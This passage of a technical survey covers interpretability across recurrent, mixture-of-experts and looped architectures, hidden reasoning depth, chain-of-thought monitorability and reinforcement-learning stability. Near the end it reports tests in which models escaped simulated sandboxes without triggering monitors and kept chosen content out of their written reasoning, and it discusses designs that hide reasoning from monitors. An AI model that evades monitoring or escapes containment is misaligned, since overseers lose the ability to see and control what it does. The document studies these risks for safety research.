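A score of 0.35 would show a real connection between features that fire on 1 percent of tokens, where it is about 70 times the chance level, but not between features that fire on half of all tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues give no firing rates. SAE features are supposed to fire rarely, but the team trained the Mamba SAE itself, and a weak sparsity penalty can leave many features slightly active on almost every token.

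The narrow range of scores is another reason for doubt. In *Towards Universality*, the best matches ranged from very poor to nearly perfect, whereas here all but three features scored between 0.35 and 0.412. A Pythia feature that was almost always on could cause this, and the reported scores don't rule it out. Its score with any Mamba feature would be roughly the Mamba feature's firing rate, so Mamba features that fired on 35 to 41 percent of tokens would all count as aligned, whatever they responded to.

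Pythia's larger dictionary could raise or lower the scores. As Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge, it gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match. But larger dictionaries also tend to split broad features into narrow ones. If three Pythia features each covered a third of what one Mamba feature covers, the best score would be 0.33, even though both models represented the same thing.

The difference in dictionary size also weakens the explanation for one of the three exceptions. This Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and times in tables, while its closest Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after times. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that a fixed-size recurrent state forces Mamba to combine unrelated patterns, but a smaller dictionary could have the same effect in any architecture.

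They also acknowledge that they have no chance baseline, and suggest using random pairs of features. That baseline would be too low, because each reported score is the best of 32,768. A better one would shift one model's firing record by several thousand tokens and repeat the whole search. The shift would preserve every firing rate but misalign the two models' records. Until someone does this, *Towards Universality* is much stronger evidence than these scores that Mamba and transformers share features.

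### Learning one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, removes the need to match features afterwards. It computes one list of feature strengths from both models' activations and uses it to rebuild each of them:

f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)

h₁ ≈ D₁f + c₁ and h₂ ≈ D₂f + c₂

A feature that matters in D₁ but hardly at all in D₂ is specific to the first model. Safety researchers have the most reason to examine features that appear only in the new model, because earlier work on transformers can't have described them.

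*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports a crosscoder that explained about 87 percent of the variance in the activations of an MoE model and a dense one. Far fewer features were specific to the MoE model than to the dense model. The MoE-specific features fired more often than the shared ones, so some of them may capture a general difference between the two models' activations rather than a concept. The researchers still have to check what the features mean.

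*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents several crosscoders, including one for the MoE model GPT-OSS-20B and a dense DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Training used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. When a feature's description suggested a difference in behaviour, the researchers steered with the feature to test whether it had that effect. Neither work covers recurrent models.

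### Moving probes and steering vectors

Researchers can also translate between models with a linear map. They run both models on the same ordinary texts and fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict the second model's activations from the first's, so that h₂ ≈ M h₁ + b. Adding a steering vector v to h₁ changes this prediction by Mv, so the translated steering vector is Mv, without the offset. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which describes steering large models with vectors from small ones, gives a formula that also adds the offset. This would shift every translated vector by b, regardless of the behaviour it was meant to produce.

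Two other papers use variants of this idea. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the matrix on the models' unembedding vectors and steers an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from its 1- and 3-billion-parameter relatives. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) replaces a model's residual vector with a translated one instead of adding a steering vector to it.

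Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested such maps on the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted a map in each direction between each pair of models, using 12,800 texts unrelated to the concepts they planned to test.

Probes need a different map from steering vectors. A probe for the first model computes w · h₁, but the second model supplies only h₂. A reverse map N gives the estimate h₁ ≈ N h₂, leaving out the offset, and so

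w · h₁ ≈ w · (N h₂) = (Nᵀw) · h₂

The translated probe is Nᵀw. The table shows the performance of each translated probe or steering vector as a share of the performance of the target model's own. For probes, performance is AUROC minus the chance level of 0.5.

| Concept | Translated probe | Translated steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| Whether the model can find a correct answer | 89–96% | 30–79% |

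If the target model's own truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.97, a translated one would score about 0.88 to 0.93, which is good for a probe trained without any labelled examples from the target model. Steering vectors lost more performance in translation than probes did in 11 of the 12 comparisons for truthfulness and sentiment.

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds for calling a concept shared for reading, for steering or for both. Only two of the twelve comparisons passed both thresholds. In each, a sentiment direction transferred from a plain attention model to the Qwen hybrid, so the hybrid's recurrent layers were evidently not a barrier. But nine comparisons were inconclusive by the same rules, and three models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from other differences.

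Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on ordinary text but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the choice of texts mattered when they moved a refusal direction between models.

Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering it. In the same experiments, the best truthfulness probe steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the difference between average activations, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Similar probes could therefore detect a concept in two models even if steering it requires a different vector in each.

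A developer who still has the labelled texts can refit a probe, so translation is most useful when the labels are private, when they depend on a particular model's behaviour, or when the tool takes a lot of compute to retrain, as a large SAE does.

### Must a method work on every architecture?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how hard they should try to make their methods independent of architecture. Some think it hardly matters, because once they have explained how one model speaks fluent English, explaining a second should be much easier. Nobody can fully explain how even GPT-2, a model from 2019, does this, and nobody knows how to write a program by hand that does it. These researchers conclude that the field should use whatever works on the models it has, including tools that depend on attention heads.

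A related argument is that safety may require only one interpretable model at each level of capability, if someone can persuade developers to use it. Hardware makes this harder, because a developer who kept the plain transformer for interpretability would have a larger KV cache and slower generation on long texts than competitors who did not.

Those who value architecture-independent methods reply that such methods are more likely to be right. If different architectures learn similar algorithms, a method that describes the algorithm should work on all of them. A method that works on only one may be describing how that architecture implements the algorithm. For example, *Towards Universality* found almost no similarity between individual neurons in Pythia and activations inside Mamba's layers, although SAE features from the same two models matched well.

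A method can work across architectures because it reflects the training text. Any two models that read English need to recognise commas, so their comma features will match even if they use commas in different ways. Agreement between architectures is more convincing when it comes from interventions. Sadeghi and Becker's steering results are therefore more informative than a high correlation between features, even though their steering vectors transferred less well than their probes.

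Another reply is that language models may not be the systems that matter most. If the first AI able to cause a catastrophe works differently, methods tied to language models will explain only weaker systems. The best answer is that the change will probably be gradual. Developers can add new kinds of layer to a residual stream one at a time, as they have done with recurrence, and language models will probably help build and monitor whatever comes next. But the evidence for shared features comes mainly from models trained to predict similar text. A system that learned mostly by acting in the world would be less likely to share them, and the loose agreement between vision and language models is a reason for caution.

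The work on Mamba's circuits partly supports the first side. Researchers knew what to look for in Mamba because they knew how GPT-2 chooses a name, and the idea behind ROME also worked in Mamba once they had found a suitable matrix to edit. But they had to invent new interventions to study the name circuit, and the circuit's central step is still unexplained. The claim that a second model will be much easier to explain is untested, because nobody has finished explaining a first one.

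The evidence shows that simple features carry over well enough that a description of them in a transformer is a good first guess about a recurrent model. For complex features, researchers should treat the transformer finding as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the new model. Because large open-weight hybrids are now available, researchers can run these tests before anyone fully understands a transformer.

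## What happens when layers are looped or the residual stream is rerouted?

The methods that worked on recurrent and mixture-of-experts models mostly relied on a single residual stream that passes through each layer once. In 2026, several developers changed this too. DeepSeek V4 carries four parallel streams for each token, Kimi K3's layers choose which earlier outputs to read, and GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice. Most open-weight models still use the earlier design, but these three are among the largest open-weight models.

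In the plain design, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers, and two methods use this sum. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains that the logit lens amounts to setting the outputs of the remaining layers to zero. Logit attribution divides a token's score among the layers. If u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and Fₗ(hₗ) is the output of layer l, then u · Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds directly to the token's score, ignoring the final normalisation. A layer that adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and 1 to the score of "Lyon" raises "Paris" by 2 relative to "Lyon".

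### Four streams instead of one

Hyper-connections give each token several streams, X₁ to X₄ in DeepSeek V4. A layer reads a weighted mix of them, and the model then mixes the streams with each other and adds the layer's output to each:

x = Σⱼ aⱼ Xⱼ

X′ᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ Xⱼ + bᵢ F(x)

The weights a control reading from the streams, the weights b control writing to them, and the 4 × 4 matrix M mixes them. The model computes all three partly from the token's own vectors. The purpose is better predictions, not efficiency. The chip has to move four vectors between layers instead of one, and neither the model's weights nor its KV cache gets smaller.

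In DeepSeek's version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, M has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. This has a convenient consequence. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing doesn't change the total of the four streams:

Σᵢ X′ᵢ = Σⱼ Xⱼ + (Σᵢ bᵢ) F(x)

So the total behaves like an ordinary residual stream in which each layer's output has its own weight. If the model's output step reads the four streams equally, a lens or a logit attribution can use the total. If the output step gives them different weights c, layer l's contribution to a token's score becomes

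κₗ (u · Fₗ), where κₗ = c · (M_last ⋯ Mₗ₊₁ bₗ)

This is one extra number per layer and token, which software can calculate from the recorded matrices. A lens would also have to pass the four streams through the remaining mixing matrices before applying the output step. These adaptations follow from the formulas, but only experiments can show whether the results are informative.

A probe that reads only the total of the streams could miss information that a layer receives. If one stream contains a vector v and another contains −v, they cancel in the total, but a layer that reads only the first stream still receives v. A probe or sparse autoencoder should therefore get all four vectors, which makes its input four times as long. It could instead read x, the mix that goes into the next layer, but x may leave out information that only later layers use.

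Steering a model with four residual streams requires choosing which streams to add the steering vector v to. Adding v to all four streams changes the next layer's input by (Σⱼ aⱼ) v, so the strength of the edit varies with the reading weights aⱼ. If v is added to only one stream, it spreads to the others as the streams mix. For example, if two streams each keep 90 percent of their content and pass 10 percent to the other at every layer, a vector added to the first is split 0.9 to 0.1 after one layer and 0.55 to 0.45 after ten.

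### Layers that choose what to read

Attention residuals replace the running sum with a choice. Each layer scores the earlier outputs o₀, o₁, o₂ and so on, where o₀ is the embedding, and reads a weighted average:

hₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢ oᵢ

αₗᵢ = softmax over i of (wₗ · norm(oᵢ))

Here wₗ is a learned vector for layer l. Storing every layer's output would take a lot of memory, so Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Within a block, the layers add their outputs in the usual way, and each layer selects from the sums of the finished blocks and the running sum of its own block. Like hyper-connections, this improves predictions but adds a little overhead, and it saves neither memory nor computation.

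Steering changes the most. In a plain transformer, a vector added to the input of layer 40 stays in the stream for all later layers. With attention residuals, layer 41 rebuilds its input from the stored sums, so an edit to layer 40's input directly affects only layer 40. To make the edit last, the software has to add the vector to a stored sum. The effect on a later layer then depends on the weight that layer gives to that sum, and a large edit can change the weight.

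The same weights affect probes. Suppose the third block writes a feature with a strength of 10. A layer that gives that block a weight of 0.05 receives the feature at a strength of 0.5, and a later layer with a weight of 0.6 receives it at 6. A probe on the earlier layer might find almost nothing, although the information is still in the model. This could explain the gap on K3 between Hollinsworth and colleagues' single-layer lie detectors and those that combined many tokens and layers. Giving a probe all eight block sums at a single token could test this. If attention residuals caused the gap, most of it should disappear.

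A lens can decode hₗ, but that mix serves layer l's own computation, not token prediction. It can instead combine the blocks finished so far using the output step's weights, rescaled to sum to 1, which is closer to setting the remaining layers to zero. Logit attribution is simpler because the final vector is also a weighted average. Each block's contribution to a token's score is its weight times u · oᵢ. The weights also show directly which blocks each layer reads, but as with attention between tokens, a large weight doesn't prove that the layer uses what it reads.

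### Running the same layers again

GLM-5.4 has 78 layers. According to Raschka's gallery, the first 26 run once, the next 28 run twice, and the last 24 run once, which makes 26 + 56 + 24 = 106 layer applications per token. A looped model stores fewer weights than an ordinary model that applies as many layers per token, but it does about as much arithmetic. It probably doesn't generate text faster, because the looped layers are usually too large for the chip's fast memory, so the chip has to read their weights again on each pass.

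The table lists four looped models from the gallery. The last column shows the cache each would need if all its layers ran once.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layer applications | Cache per token | Cache without the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | 44 | 176 KiB | 88 KiB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 48 | 192 KiB | 96 KiB |
| NVIDIA's 4B looped model | 36 | 56 | 224 KiB | 144 KiB |
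| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 106 | 93 KiB | 93 KiB |

The first three store separate keys and values for every pass, so looping enlarges their caches. GLM-5.4 avoids this by having its layers reuse, on the second pass, the keys and values they selected on the first, and add new ones for only the last 128 tokens. If the second pass stored a full set, the cache would take about 126 KiB per token.

The extra passes also help less than extra layers would. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, reports that Nanbeige's developers got the best trade-off with two passes, which kept about 75 percent of a standard architecture's token efficiency. More passes hardly improved the model and made training much slower.

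When layers are looped, a layer number no longer identifies a single vector. Layer 40 of GLM-5.4 runs as the 40th step and again as the 68th, so anyone using a probe has to specify which pass it reads. Errors here can be easy to miss, because interpretability software commonly attaches to a layer by name and acts each time the layer runs. Software that keeps only the latest activation loses the one from the first pass, and software that adds a steering vector adds it twice.

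Editing weights has a similar problem, because changing a fact stored in layer 40 affects both passes. Removing a head also removes it from both, even if it does different things in each, so a circuit diagram needs a separate entry for each pass. But the same weights read the vectors on both passes, so many features may keep their directions. Researchers could check this by testing a probe trained on the first pass on the second. If it worked, one sparse autoencoder might work for both passes.

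Logit attribution for GLM-5.4 has 106 layer terms instead of 78, each multiplied by a gate that controls how much of the update enters the stream. Other looped models require more changes to the method. In Inkling 2 Mini, all three passes start from the output of the first six layers, and the second and third also receive a gated message from the pass before. The first pass's updates therefore reach the output only through these messages, so an attribution has to follow them. NVIDIA's model normalises its vectors as it updates them, which rescales everything earlier layers wrote. The tuned lens may not make sense there, since it relies on an otherwise unchanged stream.

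### What lenses find in looped models

The best-known test case is Huginn, an experimental model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening blocks, four blocks that it repeats, and two closing blocks, so a token passes through 132 blocks when the loop runs 32 times. The loop starts from a random vector, so the same prompt can produce different activations in the early passes. Researchers should therefore fix the random vector or average over several.

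*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn by giving it arithmetic problems and decoding its vectors with the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the model's closing blocks before the output step. It found little evidence that intermediate results appeared in order before the answer. The decoded results also depended heavily on the lens and on which of the four repeated blocks the vector came from, so someone who tried only one lens at one point in the loop could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

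Vectors from the ends of passes seem easier to read. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that in four families of looped models, the software can decode each pass's vector into a prediction of the same next token, though earlier passes predict it less well. The paper's method compares the last pass with an earlier one to help choose the token. It raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on a mathematics competition from 61.88 to 73.33 percent, and Huginn's score on a programming test from 22.56 to 31.71 percent.

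These gains are better evidence than a readable lens alone, because they show that the early predictions contain information that can improve the output. But they concern the next token, and a model's guess at that token could be clear after each pass while the reasoning behind it remained unreadable. That would fit the Huginn results.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate results and sometimes undo finished solutions. A probe that reads only the final pass would miss the earlier result, while one that reads every pass may flag an idea the model later discarded. The paper proposes another kind of residual connection, which keeps a running summary of earlier passes and learns how much of each update to accept. The model that used it had only 7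 million parameters and solved puzzles such as sudoku, so language models may behave differently.

### Why limited depth pushes reasoning into text

Loops also affect the monitoring of written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that a transformer can pass a result from a high layer back to a low layer only by writing it as text. Suppose a calculation has 500 steps, each step needs the previous result, and one layer can do one step. A model with 78 layers has to run at least seven times, so it must write down at least six intermediate results, which a monitor can read. With 106 layer applications per run, it needs at least five runs and must write down at least four intermediate results. A model that could repeat its loop without limit would need to write only the answer.

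Looping alone doesn't make a model harder to monitor. Nanbeige's 44 layer applications allow about as much hidden computation as 44 ordinary layers would. Sheffield and colleagues make the same point about replacing 120 layers with two passes through 60. They worry about how easily developers could add passes. Open-weight models have deepened so slowly that doubling their depth with a loop would match years of ordinary scaling. The sudoku solver kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Sheffield and colleagues put every open-weight model that reasons in text at a hidden depth of 17,000 or less, so the solver would exceed them all even if each step counted as a single operation.

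Hidden depth also depends on how a loop shares its cache. GLM-5.4's second pass reads keys and values from the first, so information still moves only upward. If the first pass could instead read what the second pass had stored for earlier tokens, a late result could return to an early layer without passing through text, and the hidden depth would grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues cite a LessWrong post by MBaert that raises this concern about recurrent designs. Developers have a reason to try sharing the cache this way because it would save memory.

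### Reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning goes further than looping: a model such as Meta's COCONUT feeds its final vector back in as the next input. A vector can hold far more than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 163,840 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 two-byte numbers takes up 114,688 bits. A model won't use all of that capacity, but it has much less need to compress a thought into a word that people know.

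Researchers can still decode the vectors and compare the results with the known intermediate steps of a task. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the logit lens to CODI, a model that reasons in vectors, on problems where each value depends on the one before. If the model works step by step, the correct values should become readable one after another along the sequence of vectors. A final answer that is readable unusually early suggests a shortcut. The method is harder to use for safety because nobody knows the correct intermediate steps of a model's hidden plan.

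### How much can a design hide?

Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without an interpretable step, sets a limit on hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures because of it. The measure depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues count a written token as interpretable if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand, and if its developers neither added outputs with new meanings nor changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, a developer can calculate the depth before training starts.

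Reinforcement learning can turn written reasoning into text that nobody can follow. The rule also misses this change, because the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately accept this limitation because legibility is harder to define and measure.

The depth of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, depends heavily on whether what passes between its rounds of revision counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth at 608,016 if it is opaque, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, and at 23,571 if it is interpretable, which is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

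Absolute depths from different papers aren't comparable either. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports a depth of 21,235 at 256,000 tokens for the ordinary Gemma 4 model, which has 30 layers and a width of 2,816. Sheffield and colleagues' formula for a standard transformer gives about 2,490, less than an eighth as much. The two papers count operations differently, and the higher figure is an automatic upper bound. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend publishing the depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, calculated in the same way.

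They also found unusually high depth per layer in both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but only K3's worries them. They attribute DeepSeek's to very small calculations that happen to run in sequence. The likely source is the calculation of the 4 × 4 mixing matrix, which is so small that it leaves little room for hidden planning. The standard procedure rescales the matrix's rows and columns in turn about 20 times to make them sum to 1. Each round takes about six consecutive operations, so one matrix adds about 120 to the depth. Their formula gives only 86 for an entire layer with a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens.

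K3's extra depth comes from its recurrent layers. Combining two delta-rule updates means multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices, which takes about eight sequential operations, while combining two of Mamba-2's decay factors takes a single multiplication. Combining the updates for 131,072 tokens in pairs takes 17 rounds, or about 136 sequential operations in each recurrent layer. These operations carry information along the whole text, so they could do more useful hidden work than the rescaling does. But the update is linear in the state, and it is unclear how much reasoning a model can do with it.

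Even an accurate figure is only an upper limit on a model's hidden reasoning. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that deeper models don't use their additional layers for more complex computation. If so, ordinary transformers have unused capacity for hidden reasoning, and a better-trained model could use it without a change of architecture.

### The dispute over Astra

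These arguments became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The news site The Information had reported that the model used a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report was true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI has not published Astra's design.

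OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out thousands of hidden passes, but the models could still use a loop. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

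Whatever the cause, Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than theirs did. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers expected, according to the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

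One of those tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. These times are estimates of difficulty, so the increase doesn't mean that Astra does seven times as many steps in sequence.

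### Better pretraining has a similar effect

Models also get better at unwritten reasoning when they get better at predicting text, so a loop may not explain this jump. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Lower perplexity after pretraining improved unwritten reasoning, and so did some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

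The researchers call both signs imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and argues that a looped architecture can add to the effect.

This makes sense if architecture limits how much hidden reasoning a model can do and training determines how close it gets to that limit. A better-trained model may recognise a problem type at once, or do in one layer what used to take three. Keeping the plain transformer would then preserve the limit, but models could still get closer to it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement came from architecture and how much from training. A clean test would be to train a looped model and an ordinary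 one to the same perplexity, then compare the hardest problems each can solve without writing out its reasoning.

Disclosure would help in the meantime. A 2025 paper by Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice provides for filing this information with the EU's AI Office.

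### What monitors lose without the text

If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on a model's actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A model that needs fewer written steps therefore gives a monitor less evidence, even if it hides nothing on purpose.

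The AI Security Institute tested monitors that saw only actions by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs.

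The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Monitors that saw only actions also did better on long tasks, and caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. For now, monitoring seems weakest against harm that takes few steps, for which a model has little need to write anything down.

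## Does alignment training carry over to new architectures?

The harder a model is to monitor, the more its developers depend on training it to behave well. Preference training and reinforcement learning should carry over to new architectures, because they treat the network as a function that assigns probabilities to outputs. Developers have already used reinforcement learning on very large hybrid models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that combines Mamba, attention and MoE layers and was trained with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. According to codepointer, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of Kimi K3, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to match all nine.

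The difficulties in carrying alignment training over to new architectures come from the probabilities that models assign to answers. Two programs running the same MoE or hybrid model can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same answer, and a text diffusion model doesn't supply an exact probability.

### The ratio in the update

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs. An inference program writes several answers to each prompt as fast as it can, and a separate training program adjusts the weights once the answers have scores. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, an answer's advantage A is essentially its score minus the average score for the same prompt. For each token, the training program computes

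wₜ = p_new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p_old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p_old uses the weights that wrote the answer and p_new uses the current ones. They differ because developers often split a batch of answers into several parts and update the weights after each part. The update then tries to increase the average of

min(wₜ A, clip(wₜ) A)

where clip keeps the ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.27. Once a good answer's token has become more than 1.27 times as probable, it stops affecting the update.

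In an MoE model this ratio can jump. In the earlier example of a layer with four experts, raising one score by 0.02 swapped the experts and changed the output's second number from 0.538 to −0.542. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the chosen token's logit exceeds the other's by twice that number. The swap then lowers the chosen token's probability from 0.75 to 0.25, so w = 0.34, although the weights have hardly changed. If the experts swap the other way, w = 2.95. For a bad answer, whose A is negative, the clip doesn't limit a ratio this high, and the update pushes the token's probability down almost three times as hard as it should. One swap among dozens of layers usually has a much smaller effect, but swaps are common.

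*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed about 10 percent of the experts that ran on the same answer. The inference and training programs can also produce different results before any update, because they round numbers differently. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program and ran the same text through the other. The routers' choices differed about 10 percent of the time, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense Qwen model. Even two runs of the same training program on the same text gave different results.

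### Averaging the ratio or replaying the routes

GSPO, the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues proposed, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 4,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.34 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then s = 0.99973. Every token in the answer gets this same weight, so a single swapped expert can't triple the push on one word.

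These averages stay so close to 1 that the Qwen team set the clipping limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO clips whole answers, and it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but the model still improved more for the same amount of computation. The team had previously needed to replay expert choices to make GRPO work on this model. GSPO worked without the replay, and the team used it to train the Qwen3 models.

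With replay, the inference program records which experts it used for each token, and the training program uses the same ones. The training program still calculates the experts' weights from its own router scores, so the router can keep learning. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's. The table gives the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks in runs of up to 180 steps, starting from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B. The correction in the second row multiplies each token's update by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, up to a cap.

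| Method | One update per batch | Collapse | Eight updates per batch | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.23 | step 60 | 48.84 | step 120 |
| GRPO with capped correction | 66.24 | step 105 | not tested | |
| GSPO | not tested | | 66.76 | none |
| GRPO with replay | 71.83 | none | 68.05 | none |
| GSPO with replay | not tested | | 69.00 | none |

Each score is the best point of a single run, so the small differences between the stable methods mean little, but the collapses are much clearer.

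The Qwen team later got a different result. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio into two factors:

p_new,train / p_old,inference = (p_old,train / p_old,inference) × (p_new,train / p_old,train)

The left factor measures the mismatch between programs, and the right factor measures how outdated the answers are. The selected experts can change in either factor. With one update per batch, correcting for the mismatch was enough to keep training stable. Adding replay brought no improvement, and training with replay but without the correction collapsed, although it had remained stable in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The Qwen team suggests that those runs were too short to show the problem, and that its own use of 8-bit numbers for inference was a harsher test. With several updates per batch, training needed both replay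 and clipping to remain stable.

Replay can train experts that the current router would not choose. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, gives the example of a token that used experts 2 and 7 when the model wrote the answer, but is routed to experts 2 and 8 in the training program. Without replay, the update changes expert 8, which had no part in the answer. But if the weights have since changed and the router would now choose expert 8, replay keeps training expert 7. *PR2* (2026) warns that this can keep updates from reaching newly active experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) instead leaves the routing alone and discards answers whose routes have changed too much.

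The records also take up about 60 MB for a 32,000-token answer from a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token. The same formula gives about 6 GB for a million-token answer from Kimi K3. The Miles developers left replay off when they trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, partly because replay may help little when generation and training run at the same time and answers are outdated for other reasons.

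Dense models, which have no routing, can also collapse. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) reports that four dense models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all collapsed when trained with the default software, in which one program rounded certain intermediate results to 16 bits while the other kept 32. Matching the rounding in only the calculation that encodes token positions prevented every collapse and added at most about 2 percent to the training computation. In one model, this change reduced the KL divergence between the programs by only 3.4 percent, so the average gap between them is a poor guide to whether training will collapse. MoE layers seem to worsen a problem that dense models already have.

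### Rounding errors in a recurrent state

Recurrent layers add another source of mismatch. The 16-bit format BF16 can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. Suppose an entry in a recurrent state stored in BF16 equals 1, the layer applies no decay, and every token adds 0.003. Each sum rounds back to 1, so after 100 tokens the entry is still 1 when it should be 1.3. A KV cache avoids this because the program rounds each entry once and never rewrites it.

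*Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes this problem in the Ring-linear models, which combine linear attention, ordinary attention and MoE layers. When the inference program kept the state in BF16, errors built up as the text got longer, so the developers switched to 32-bit numbers. They also compared the training and inference programs module by module and removed other differences, including one in how routers break ties. Before these fixes, a token could in extreme cases have a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. After the fixes, the developers did not need to change the learning algorithm.

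The trained hybrids did about as well as their counterparts without linear attention. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the smaller hybrid scored 73.7 and its counterpart 74.1, while the larger hybrid scored 86.5 and its counterpart 87.0. On a reading comprehension test, the smaller hybrid scored five points lower than its counterpart and the larger one almost six points higher, so there is no consistent loss.

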